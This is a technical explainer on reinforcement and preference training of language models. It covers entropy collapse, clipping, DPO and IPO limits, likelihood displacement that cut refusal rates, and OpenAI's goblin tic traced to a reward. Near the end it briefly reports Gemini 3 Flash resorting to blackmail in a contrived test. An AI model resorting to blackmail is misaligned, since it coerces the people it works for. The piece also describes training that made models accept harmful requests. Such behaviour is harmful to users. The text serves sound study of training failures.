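Entropy can fall even when every answer gets the same reward. Huang and colleagues studied a model that samples its own answers and trains on all of them with a reward of 1. On average, the updates cancel out, because the model is learning to imitate what it already does. But any particular batch contains too many of some answers and too few of others, and training on it slightly changes the model that generates the next batch.

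Suppose a model gives two answers equally often, and each update shifts ten percentage points of probability to one of them at random. After one update the split is 60/40, and entropy has fallen from 1 bit to 0.97. The next update moves the split to 70/30 (0.88 bits) or back to 50/50 (1 bit), an average of 0.94 bits. Entropy can rise in a single step, but its average over many possible runs falls. Huang and colleagues call this variance accumulation.

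The most surprising experiment reversed the sign of the reward, so every sampled answer received −1. Average entropy still fell over time, even though the model samples likely answers most often, and penalising them most often should raise entropy.

Entropy falls on average because the rare updates that lower it are larger than the common ones that raise it. Take two answers with probabilities of 70% and 30% and a learning rate of 0.5. Seven times out of ten, the update penalises the likely answer and raises entropy from 0.88 to 0.95 bits, but the other three times it penalises the unlikely answer and lowers entropy from 0.88 to 0.67 bits. The average after one update is 0.86 bits, slightly lower than at the start.

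The theorem assumes that the average update is zero and that entropy is a concave function of the parameters along every possible update, so that a step in one direction loses more entropy than an equal step in the opposite direction gains. Concavity can fail. With two answers and a logit for each, entropy stops being concave in the gap between the logits once the likelier answer's probability passes about 82%, and beyond that point a small random step slightly raises expected entropy. In this simple case, at least, the theorem applies to a fairly balanced policy but not to one that has nearly collapsed.

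Ordinary reward training doesn't meet the first assumption either, because its average update is meant to raise the reward. GRPO also makes no update when all the answers in a group earn the same reward. The evidence that noise matters in practice comes from experiments in which Huang and colleagues removed the baseline, which exists to reduce noise. Entropy fell further without it, although the runs reached similar training rewards. The experiments used small models and a single random seed, so the size of the effect in larger runs is unknown.

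Their remedy, conditional KL regularisation, penalises changes in the relative frequencies of correct answers without penalising the policy for making fewer errors. For each correct answer in a group, the algorithm computes d = log(π/π_ref), the log of the factor by which the answer's probability has changed since training began. It then subtracts the average d of all the correct answers and penalises the difference. If two correct answers have both doubled in probability, the algorithm penalises neither. If one has tripled and the other hasn't changed, it penalises the first and gives the second an equal bonus.

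The target of conditional regularisation keeps the reference model's proportions among correct answers, so a 9:1 ratio between two of them would stay at 9:1. In tests on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a strong ordinary KL penalty severely limited the gain in reward. Conditional regularisation with a coefficient of 1 preserved about as much variety among correct answers as an ordinary penalty with a coefficient of 0.3, and gave consistently higher accuracy over 20 passes through the training data. The method requires a reward of 0 or 1 and has no effect in a group with fewer than two correct answers.

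### How clipping holds back unlikely tokens

The clipping rule in PPO and GRPO usually limits a token to 1.2 times its earlier probability within a batch, so a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. A token at 90% would have to reach 108% to hit the limit, so the rule doesn't prevent it from rising to 99.9%. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system, identifies this as a cause of entropy collapse and proposes Clip-Higher, which raises the upper limit, typically to 1.28, and leaves the lower limit at 0.8.

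The effect of this change compounds from batch to batch. A token whose probability rose to the limit in every batch would need 22 batches to go from 1% to 50% under the old limit and 16 under the new one. The lower limit applies to penalised tokens, which training stops pushing down once they have lost 20% of their probability. *DAPO* does not change this limit because loosening it would let training push the probability of unlikely tokens to zero.

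*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim et al., 2025) showed that the upper and lower clipping limits have opposite effects on entropy. The proof relies on one token having nearly all the probability at most positions in a text. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the top token had a probability of at least 90% at 78% of positions before training and at 92% of positions after 360 steps. The probability of such a token can rise only slightly in relative terms, so clipping mostly affects unlikely tokens. The upper limit blocks increases in their probability that would have raised entropy, and the lower limit blocks decreases that would have reduced it.

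To isolate the effect of clipping, Park and colleagues trained models with random rewards, which on average favour no token. With the usual clipping limits, entropy fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. When they removed the upper limit and kept the lower one, entropy rose in their Qwen model, so the effect of clipping there outweighed any fall from sampling noise. With real rewards, entropy fell more slowly without the upper limit but still fell, so clipping is one of several causes of collapse.

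Removing the upper limit also raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average pass@32 across four mathematics tests from 53.5% to 58.5%, while accuracy per attempt barely changed, from 38.0% to 38.2%. Removing only the lower limit reduced pass@32 to 50.2% and accuracy per attempt to 35.6%, although the three runs in each condition varied enough to make the loss in pass@32 uncertain.

Jin and colleagues found that clipping limits moved entropy in the same directions in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Clip-Higher prevented collapse and even raised entropy, while a looser lower limit made it fall fastest. When they updated the policy more times on each batch, entropy fell faster under the usual limits and rose faster under Clip-Higher. The extra updates raised the training reward but added less than one percentage point to accuracy on mathematics tests and lowered pass@64.

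The format used to store numbers can also shift the limits. Many training programs round log-probabilities to bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about two to three significant digits. For a token with a probability of 1%, neighbouring values of the logarithm are about 0.03 apart, so rounding can change the ratio between its new and old probabilities by up to 3%. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) proved that this rounding makes the ratio too high on average. Tokens whose probability is rising then reach the upper limit too early, and those whose probability is falling reach the lower limit too late. Both errors reduce entropy. Keeping log-probabilities in full precision avoids this. With this and other numerical fixes alone, their model completed 79% of the standard tasks and 71% of the harder ones in AppWorld, which tests how well models use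 simulated apps. They report these as the best results to date.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that Clip-Higher helps retain entropy in long training runs. In runs by Cui and colleagues, it raised entropy and accuracy early on, but training gradually became unstable and accuracy declined. *CE-GPPO* (2025) keeps part of the learning signal from tokens beyond the clipping limits instead of discarding it. Developers can raise or lower entropy by adjusting two coefficients that set how much of the signal to keep. The paper reports better results than those of GRPO and several of its successors.

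### Restraining a few tokens

Clipping treats tokens according to how far their probabilities have moved. Cui and colleagues instead developed two methods that select tokens by their contribution to the fall in entropy. Each sampled token gets a score:

score = (log p − average log p) · (A − average A)

The averages are over the whole batch, so the mean score is the covariance from the formula above, apart from a factor of p. The scores are extremely uneven. In the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the mean score was 0.003, but the mean for the top 0.02% of tokens was 5.65.

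Clip-Cov randomly selects two in every 10,000 tokens of the batch from those with very high scores and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov takes the highest-scoring tokens, between two and 20 in every 10,000, and applies a KL penalty to them if the policy moves away from the one that sampled them, but neither method changes the reward.

| Method | Average score, Qwen2.5-7B | Average score, Qwen2.5-32B |
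|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| GRPO with Clip-Higher | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

These are the paper's averages over seven mathematics tests. An unweighted mean of the individual scores gives slightly different figures and puts Clip-Cov ahead of KL-Cov for the smaller model, so the two methods perform about equally well there. The larger model gained more. KL-Cov raised its accuracy from 21.8% to 36.8% on the 2024 AIME problems and from 16.2% to 30.8% on the 2025 problems. After entropy levelled off under ordinary GRPO, it remained more than ten times as high under KL-Cov.

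The highest Clip-Cov scores appear to come from unlikely tokens in wrong answers, although *What Broke & Why* explains the method as a way to stop training from reinforcing choices that the model is already confident about. A log-probability can't exceed zero, so if the average is −0.5, even a token the model was certain of is only 0.5 above it. The largest possible advantage in a group of eight answers is 2.65, so that token's score, the product of these two numbers, can't exceed about 1.3. A score of 5.65 requires both factors to be negative, which happens when an unlikely token appears in a wrong answer.

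Measurements by Yu and colleagues fit this reading. The top 1% or so of tokens usually accounted for 70% to 99% of the positive covariance in wrong answers, depending on the training method, compared with 5% to 18% in correct answers. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov may therefore work largely by protecting unusual tokens from being penalized when an answer is wrong.

Jin and colleagues concluded from their theory and experiments that tokens with positive advantages, rather than wrong answers, are the main cause of the collapse. They control entropy by changing the weight of positive-advantage tokens in the loss. Both findings can be true, since a very large number of confident tokens with small scores can outweigh a few extreme ones.

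### Keeping entropy near a target

A fixed setting can work early in a run and fail later, so Petrenko and colleagues propose two adaptive methods. REPO alters the advantages that tokens receive, and ADAPO changes the clipping limits. In both, a controller compares current entropy with a target and strengthens or weakens the correction.

These methods worked best with several policy updates on the same batch, and nearly matched training that samples new answers for every update. The trained models also learned a new task better afterward. This benefit is easy to overlook because a collapsed policy may do well on its current task but have too little variety left to learn another.

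Petrenko and colleagues also found that entropy throughout training mattered more than its final value. Runs in which entropy collapsed early ended with lower accuracy, while a drop in the last few steps made almost no difference. This fits the idea that entropy is useful because it lets the policy discover things, since there is little time left to learn from a discovery by the end of a run.

### When entropy is a poor guide

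Higher entropy does not reliably go with higher accuracy. Cui and colleagues saw no relationship between the level of entropy their methods produced and the model's accuracy. Jin and colleagues found that the correlation depended on the test. It was weak on most tests but −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, where accuracy tended to be higher when entropy was lower.

Yu and colleagues compared six training methods on Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, using the same 8,000 problems for each. GTPO, a variant of GRPO that curbs entropy growth, drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training. The table gives results on MATH500, with accuracy measured on one answer per problem, generated by always choosing the most likely token. The last column, based on a separate set of problems, compares the effective number of distinct correct strategies with that of the base model.

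| Model and method | Accuracy | pass@64 | Strategies retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, base model | 48.6% | 92.8% | 100% |
| 3B, GRPO | 63.8% | 93.0% | 94.2% |
| 3B, GTPO | 61.0% | 85.6% | 83.7% |
| 7B, base model | 36.0% | 94.8% | 100% |
| 7B, GRPO | 71.8% | 93.0% | 89.6% |
| 7B, GTPO | 71.0% | 89.6% | 85.9% |

GTPO's accuracy was close to GRPO's, so near-zero entropy did not ruin the model's best answer. However, it coincided with the lowest pass@64 and the fewest remaining strategies at both sizes. A developer who samples 64 answers per problem and checks them would notice this loss, but one who needs only a single answer might never notice it.

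Keeping more entropy did not reliably help either. At the smaller size, Clip-Cov had the highest average accuracy over five tests but finished with some of the lowest entropy, while KL-Cov kept more entropy and scored lower. These rankings are uncertain because Yu and colleagues ran each method only once and some tests have only a few dozen problems.

Wrong answers had higher token entropy than correct ones in all 12 trained models when compared on the same problems, and the difference was statistically clear in ten. High entropy can therefore mean that a model has many ways of solving a problem or many ways of getting it wrong. Average entropy also can't distinguish a new strategy from a new wording of an old one. The number of strategies a model retained predicted pass@64 better than entropy did, but this finding is tentative because there were only five or six models at each size.

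### A run that fell from 60.8% to 0.2%

One of the 12 runs failed completely. Under Clip-Cov, the 7-billion-parameter model still solved 60.8% of MATH500 problems at step 3,600. (The paper lists 72.8% for this checkpoint in its results table and does not explain the difference.) By step 4,000, accuracy had dropped to 0.2%, and it never recovered. Over the same period, answers grew until they reached the token limit, and the share with a final answer in the required box fell from 95.2% to 1.0%.

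Yu and colleagues suggest that the failure reinforced itself. An answer that reaches the length limit before its final line receives no reward, even if its reasoning is sound. GRPO-style training can correct this as long as some answers in each group finish and succeed. As failures become more common, fewer groups contain a success to learn from. When half of all answers succeed, 99.6% of groups of eight contain at least one success. That share falls to 34% when the success rate is 5%, and to 8% when it is 1%.

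Groups in which every answer fails do not train the policy to write shorter answers, so more answers in the next batch reach the length limit. In most updates around the time of the failure, all the answers within each group received the same reward. Clip-Cov also selected almost no tokens, because a token with zero advantage has a score near zero, which is below the selection threshold.

This explains the run's failure to recover better than it explains how the trouble began. Once all the rewards in a group are equal, the group can't make the policy worse, so something else must have lengthened the answers, and Yu and colleagues do not identify it. Clip-Cov worked well on the smaller model, and one failed run is not enough to tell how often the method breaks down. Skipping groups in which every answer fails, as some training systems do, would save computation but would not help the policy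 escape, since those groups contain no finished answers to reinforce.

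## Direct preference optimisation and the limits of its restraint

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can't stall for lack of successful samples, because it learns from a fixed set of preference pairs and samples no new answers during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presented it as a simpler way to reach the same optimum as RLHF, with the KL penalty built in. In practice, the penalty restrains DPO much less than the formula suggests.

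Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β · log Z

so any policy implies a reward for every response. Both responses to a prompt share the same Z, which cancels in the difference between their rewards. Let h be the amount by which training has shifted the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one:

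h = log [π(preferred) / π(rejected)] − log [π_ref(preferred) / π_ref(rejected)]

The predicted chance that a rater prefers the first response is 1 / (1 + e^(−βh)), and DPO minimises the negative logarithm of that chance:

loss = log (1 + e^(−βh))

Before training, h is zero and the loss is 0.69. At β = 0.1, the loss is 0.31 when h reaches 10 and 0.007 when h reaches 50. Each update pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down, but the push weakens as h grows.

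### When one response always wins

Suppose raters prefer A to B 80% of the time, and the data contain many votes on this pair. The average loss is lowest when the predicted chance that A is preferred is also 80%, which happens at βh = 1.39. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between A and B, the best policy gives A 80% at β = 1 and 53% at β = 10, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model, as intended.

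If A wins every vote, the loss keeps falling as h grows and never reaches a minimum. The optimal policy then gives B zero probability, whatever the value of β. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) identified this problem in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Unanimous votes are common in real data, because a pair with only one vote is always unanimous. Even three votes will all agree 52% of the time when the true preference for one response is 80%.

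A real run stops before h becomes infinite, so β still affects the result. At β = 10, the loss is down to 0.007 when A's probability is 62%, and it falls very slowly after that. At β = 0.1, the loss reaches 0.007 only when B's probability has fallen to about 2 × 10⁻²². With the small values of β that developers commonly use, stopping early may therefore restrain the policy more than the penalty does.

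RLHF with a separate reward model has the same problem in theory, since a response that always beats another should get an infinitely higher reward. But developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. If two responses' rewards differ by five points, then at β = 1 the optimal odds of the better response over the other rise by a factor of about 148. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that DPO lacks this protection because it skips the reward model.

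Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), gives h a fixed target:

loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

IPO penalises overshooting the target as much as falling short of it. If two responses start out equally likely and one always wins, IPO raises the winner's probability to 51% when β = 10, 62% when β = 1 and 99.3% when β = 0.1. In a test with three possible responses and 18,000 training steps, DPO put all the probability on the winner at every β tried, while IPO stayed closer to the reference model as β increased. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses IPO for the same reason, arguing that DPO's implied reward has no upper limit and can outweigh the KL term.

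IPO has weaknesses of its own. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) argues that IPO gives every pair the same target, so training pushes too hard on nearly tied pairs and too gently on pairs with a clear winner. Conflicting votes on the same pair would average out to a smaller target, but most pairs get only one vote. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that the target is also relative to the reference model. If the reference model makes the rejected response 1,000 times as likely as the preferred one, a model trained with IPO at β = 0.1 can reach the target while still making the rejected response 6.7 times as likely.

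### Both responses can lose probability

DPO and IPO both control the ratio between the probabilities of two responses, but not the probability of each one. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) noted this gap in IPO. The preferred response can become less likely as long as the probability of the rejected one falls faster. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement.

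Suppose a model can answer No, Never or Yes, and a developer trains it to prefer No to Never.

| Answer | Before training | After training | Another policy with the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | 60% | 44.7% | 89.7% |
| Never (rejected) | 30% | 0.15% | 0.3% |
| Yes | 10% | 55.1% | 10% |

In both trained policies h is 5, so DPO has no reason to choose the one that still says No.

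The geometry of the network can make the bad outcome more likely. Before each token, the model computes a hidden embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text so far. It scores each possible token by multiplying this list, number by number, with the token's list and adding the results. In this example, the tokens' lists are (−2, 1) for No, (−3, −1) for Never and (2, 0) for Yes, where the first number represents agreement. Training moves the hidden embedding in the direction of No minus Never, which is (1, 2). Adding (1, 2) to the embedding leaves No's score unchanged, lowers Never's by 5 and raises Yes's by 2, which produces the "after training" column. Yes's score rises because Never has a lower agreement number than No, so moving away from Never also moves the embedding towards Yes.

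Razin and colleagues first tested this by training small models with DPO on one prompt at a time. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer No to Never, the probability of No fell from 85% to 1%, and Yes was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer Sure to Yes, the probability of Sure fell from 98% to 39%, while Maybe, No and Never gained. But these are the largest drops at any point in training, and the reversals of meaning were temporary. In OLMo-1B, Yes had gained 40 percentage points after five steps, but by step 25 most of the probability was on "no" with a space before it, which is a separate token. By step 100, no run had a token with the opposite meaning among the three that had gained most.

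IPO did not prevent displacement either. In OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 88% to 1% under IPO, although the drops in the other two models were much smaller than under DPO.

### Training to refuse that produced fewer refusals

A second experiment measured the effect after a complete training run. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. The training prompts were about 370 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench collection. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each response a refusal or non-refusal. Refusals ranked above non-refusals, and a reward model broke ties.

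| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and refusals fell by similar amounts on prompts held back for testing. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so DPO was mostly making one refusal less likely relative to another, as with No and Never. The team chose the highest learning rate at which the loss still fell, so a lower one might have done less damage. The experiment doesn't show how far refusals would fall in larger or newer models, but the loss function could cause the same problem in them.

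To find the harmful pairs, Razin and colleagues developed the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let a be the sum of the model's hidden embeddings over the preferred response, and b the same sum over the rejected one. Then

CHES = a · b − a · a

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. The team trained models on sets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference data set, with each set drawn from a different part of the CHES range. The higher the scores in a set, the more probability the preferred responses lost. In the sets with the lowest scores, the preferred responses gained probability. Counting the edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

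A longer rejected response tends to raise the score, so the refusal data were scored with a version that corrects for length. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, about 18 pairs, prevented the fall in refusals. It also raised refusal rates more than the usual remedy, which adds an SFT term to the loss to keep the preferred response likely. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but refusals fell again when more were kept.

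Discarding at least 85% of the data is a serious drawback. Displacement also disappeared when Razin and colleagues used pairs of one refusal and one non-refusal taken from other models. A developer who can label responses by type could therefore build such pairs directly. CHES is more useful when nobody knows in advance which differences matter.

### When a minority view disappears

On questions of taste or opinion, raters may disagree because they want different things. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term "preference collapse" for training that nearly eliminates a minority preference. Their analysis concerns RLHF, but it also applies to DPO where the two have the same optimum.

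If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, a reward model that fits this perfectly scores the first 0.04 points higher. Without a penalty, the best policy always gives the majority's answer. A KL penalty with a small β barely helps, because even slight reward gaps then outweigh it. Raising β to 1 restores the 51/49 split, but only if the reference model gives both answers equal probability.

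Xiao and colleagues want the policy to reproduce the raters' proportions, which they call preference matching. They prove that this requires replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of a fixed weight, so that training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − log π(y | x)

The optimum is proportional to exp(r), and the reference model no longer affects it. For the two answers above, exp(0.04) is 51/49.

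But this target gives every possible string of tokens some probability. A nonsensical response that scores ten points below a sensible one gets only about 0.005% as much probability, but a million such responses together are 45 times as probable as the sensible one. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B this way, its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable its text is, rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. They therefore restricted the entropy bonus to responses that are reasonably likely under the reference model and kept the KL penalty for the rest.

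The restricted version reduced the mismatch between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 in Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 in OPT-1.3B. A mismatch of 1.57 is still large, equal to that of a policy that is certain of a response the reward model gave only a 21% chance of being preferred. In Llama-2-7B, average response length rose from 108 to 254 tokens while entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, so the better match did not make the text more varied by that measure. The test used pairs of sampled responses and did not measure whether minority opinions survived.

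Preference matching is also the wrong goal for questions of fact, and Xiao and colleagues limit it to prompts without a single correct answer.

### Repeating DPO on fresh samples

Developers often run DPO in rounds. The current policy generates new responses, a person or reward model compares them, and the policy trains on those comparisons. The policy from one round usually becomes the reference model for the next, and *TPMM-DPO* (2026) warns that this carries errors forward and can amplify them.

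Changing the reference model also weakens the restraint. Each round multiplies the previous policy by exp(r/β), so if the rewards stay the same and every round reaches its optimum, then after n rounds

π_n(y) ∝ π_0(y) · exp(n · r(y)/β)

Ten rounds at β = 0.1 have the same effect as one round at β = 0.01. Suppose 51% of preferences favour one of two answers, and the model starts out equally likely to give either. At β = 0.1, the probability that it gives the majority's answer rises to 60% after one round and 98% after ten.

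*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tests a version with no rater. Repeating the training usually added little, hence the title, but some of the DPO runs were exceptions. Qwen3-4B-Instruct was first given a trait using a small seed data set. Later cycles treated responses from the newly trained model as preferred and those from the original model as rejected. The newer model therefore won every comparison, and DPO's penalty fails in that case. Two traits, labelled "lucky" and "bliss", grew over the cycles, in some runs to an extreme. The text stayed more coherent than under supervised training, but sentence length collapsed. This is a degenerate feedback loop because each cycle's output becomes the next cycle's preferred responses.

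Repetition doesn't always lead to a fixed answer. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses circular preferences, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so whichever answer a policy favours, another beats it. The paper proves that under some settings the policy keeps oscillating around a balanced mixture without settling there.

Fresh samples can also repair displacement. In the No, Never and Yes example, the trained policy answers Yes 55% of the time, so about half of all new pairs would compare No with Yes, and a rater could correct the error. The original data compared only No with Never, so raters had no chance to correct it.

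The repair depends on the two samples differing. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) stresses the importance of varied candidate responses, and a policy produces fewer of them as it narrows. If a model has an independent 80% chance of refusing an unsafe request on each attempt, both samples will be refusals 64% of the time. At a refusal rate of 95%, both will be refusals 90% of the time. As the model gets closer to always refusing, more of its new training data therefore consists of paired refusals, the kind of pair that made Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse less.

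## The goblins in OpenAI's models

Between November 2025 and April 2026, ChatGPT increasingly mentioned goblins in unrelated conversations. In March, *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, a Hacker News post by pants2, quoted phrases such as "hiding exclusions like little goblins" and "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published on 29 April 2026, traces the habit to a reward meant for one optional personality.

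*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as an expression that recurs with little connection to what the conversation needs. OpenAI began checking for tics after it launched GPT-5.1 in November, because users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. At the time, the company did not find these numbers especially alarming. Bogdanovici, in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, notes that OpenAI did not give the absolute rates. A rise of 175% could mean that goblins went from 1 in 10,000 answers to 2.75 in 10,000.

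The increase after GPT-5.4 was larger, and this time OpenAI found that most mentions of goblins came from Nerdy, a personality that users could choose. Nerdy worked through a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation, which asked for an enthusiastic mentor who undercuts pretension "through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so there were about 78 times as many mentions per response with Nerdy as without it.

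*Who Put Goblins into GPT-5.5?* (2026), a blog post whose numbers appear to come from OpenAI's chart, reports that use of the word "goblin" rose by 3,881% under ChatGPT's Nerdy personality between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and fell by 3.2% under the default personality. Android Authority reported a nearly 40-fold rise for ChatGPT as a whole, but that seems to be the figure for Nerdy alone. If Nerdy's share of responses stayed the same and the other personalities behaved like the default, use of the word across ChatGPT less than tripled.

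### A reward that favoured creatures

The Nerdy prompt asks for playfulness, which explains some whimsy but hardly a fixation on goblins. OpenAI suspected that reward training was amplifying the habit. It used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare reinforcement learning answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy style tended to favour the answers with these words, scoring them higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. This is a percentage of datasets, not of individual comparisons. OpenAI doesn't report the number of datasets or the size of the score differences, and doesn't explain why the reward favoured creatures.

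Even small differences in reward could have produced a conspicuous habit. With a KL penalty at β = 0.05, a reward gap of 0.18 points raises the odds of the higher-reward output 40-fold under the optimal policy. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI has not said what penalty it used, if any.

### From one personality to the rest

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To see whether the habit spread beyond that prompt, it tracked mentions of goblins and gremlins throughout training, with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion in both cases.

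One would expect equal proportions if training changed something that both conditions share. Adding an amount c to a token's logit multiplies its odds by e^c. If c is 2.3, a token with a probability of 1% under the Nerdy prompt rises to about 9%, and one with a probability of 0.01% without the prompt rises to 0.1%. Users would notice the same adjustment far sooner under the Nerdy prompt.

OpenAI measured the two curves and inferred the transfer from them. Some other change that affected both conditions, such as new SFT data, could have produced the same curves. A training run without the Nerdy reward would help to separate these explanations, but OpenAI doesn't report one. The 3.2% decrease under the default personality is also awkward for the transfer explanation, since it suggests that little of the habit had reached most ChatGPT users by GPT-5.4. OpenAI doesn't say which model or stage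 of training the curves describe.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, ran a controlled version of the goblin episode on small open models. They fine-tuned each model on answers that always mentioned a goblin, kept the system prompt fixed during training, then tested it under other prompts. After training under persona prompts alone, the models mentioned goblins in 63.8% of answers under the training prompt and in 0.4% under other prompts. Training under the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt confined the habit to that prompt about as tightly.

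The outcome was very different when the models had first learned the habit without a system prompt. This training alone put goblins in 46.4% of answers under the other prompts, and persona training then raised the rate to 68.0%. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a model's default persona, the plain assistant it adopts without instructions, which also influences its answers under other prompts. Across 120 fine-tuned models, habits tended to spread further when the model's internal activations under the training prompt were close to those without a system prompt.

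These experiments used SFT, and reward training may spread habits more readily. But if the result also holds for reward training, the Nerdy reward would have had little effect on ordinary answers unless the default assistant already had some tendency to mention goblins. That tendency might have come from GPT-5.1's earlier goblin mentions or from training on recycled answers.

### The loop through recycled answers

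OpenAI describes a loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The word appears more often in later rollouts.
4. Developers use rollouts as examples for SFT.
5. SFT makes the model still more likely to produce the word.

This degenerate feedback loop works in the opposite direction from model collapse, since a rare word becomes common instead of disappearing.

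Recycling does not always make a habit grow. Let p be the share of answers that contain the word in one generation of models. Suppose that a share s of the next generation's SFT examples are recycled answers, that the rest contain the word at a background rate h, and that reward training multiplies the resulting rate by g. While the word is still fairly rare,

next p = g · [s · p + (1 − s) · h]

The habit grows without levelling off if g · s is above 1. If half the examples are recycled and the reward triples the rate, the habit grows by at least half in every generation. If half are recycled but the reward raises the rate by only 50%, the habit levels off at three times the background rate. If every example is recycled but no reward favours the word, the rate stays the same. This fits the earlier finding in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* that repeated training on a model's own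 outputs usually adds little.

OpenAI's evidence for the loop is weaker than its evidence for the faulty reward. It searched GPT-5.5's SFT data and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI does not say how many examples it found or whether they came from Nerdy rollouts.

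GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it showed a further increase over GPT-5.4. The Nerdy prompt can't have caused that rise, so the habit was probably in the model itself. However, GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause, so its training may have included the Nerdy reward as well as the recycled answers. It's unclear from the increase how much each contributed.

### What each fix can reach

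OpenAI made four changes, which act at different points in the process.

| Fix | What it can change | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| Retire the Nerdy personality | The prompt behind two thirds of the goblins | Any habit already in the model |
| Remove the reward that favoured creatures | Later reward training | Finished models and answers already in the SFT data |
| Filter creature words out of the training data | The recycled examples | Similar examples without a listed word |
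| Add an instruction to Codex | GPT-5.5's answers in Codex, at once | Other products and the underlying tendency |

Retiring the personality in mid-March made goblins less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking's answers. OpenAI gives no results from a later model for removing the reward or filtering the training data. In the formula above, removing the reward sets g to 1, so if half the examples are recycled, the excess over the background rate halves with each generation. Filtering the recycled answers should remove the excess in one generation if models learn the word only from examples that contain it.

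The Codex instruction was a stopgap. As quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, it bans mentions of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". OpenAI also published a command that launches Codex without the instruction. Such instructions can reduce a trained habit without eliminating it. When Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to accept harmful requests, acceptance rose from 0% to 100%, and a system prompt telling the model to refuse such requests lowered it to 26.2%.

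Their own remedy adds a KL penalty during training that applies only to answers given without a system prompt, which keeps the default assistant close to its original behaviour. They tested it on goblin training under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", which normally lets the habit spread widely. In Qwen3-4B, the penalty cut the share of answers mentioning goblins under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose from 56.0% to 61.0%. A developer could use such a penalty without knowing in advance which word will become a tic.

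### Traits that survive filtering

Filtering often works less well than the formula predicts. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that pretraining and SFT together produce most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits, so SFT data is the obvious place to remove them. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?* examined three such traits. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes doubted that the year was 2026, resorted to blackmail in a contrived test, and expressed negative emotion when users kept telling it that it was wrong.

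The team trained the base model on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and varied the teacher, the model that had written the answers. The date confusion and the blackmail persisted with answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not with Olmo's original answers, which two other models had written. This result is relevant to the team's seven hypotheses about why filters fail.

| Why a trait might survive filtering | Evidence from date confusion and blackmail |
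|---|---|
| Mild examples slip past the filter | Still possible |
| The teacher's answers carry hidden traces of the trait (subliminal learning) | Against, since teacher and student started from different weights |
| The model learns that it is Gemini and copies what it read about Gemini in pretraining | Against the simplest version, since the three traits behaved differently |
| The remaining answers imply an assistant that would have the trait | Still possible, with mild support |
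| The prompts leave the behaviour open, so the model falls back on pretraining | Against, since new answers to the same prompts changed the result |
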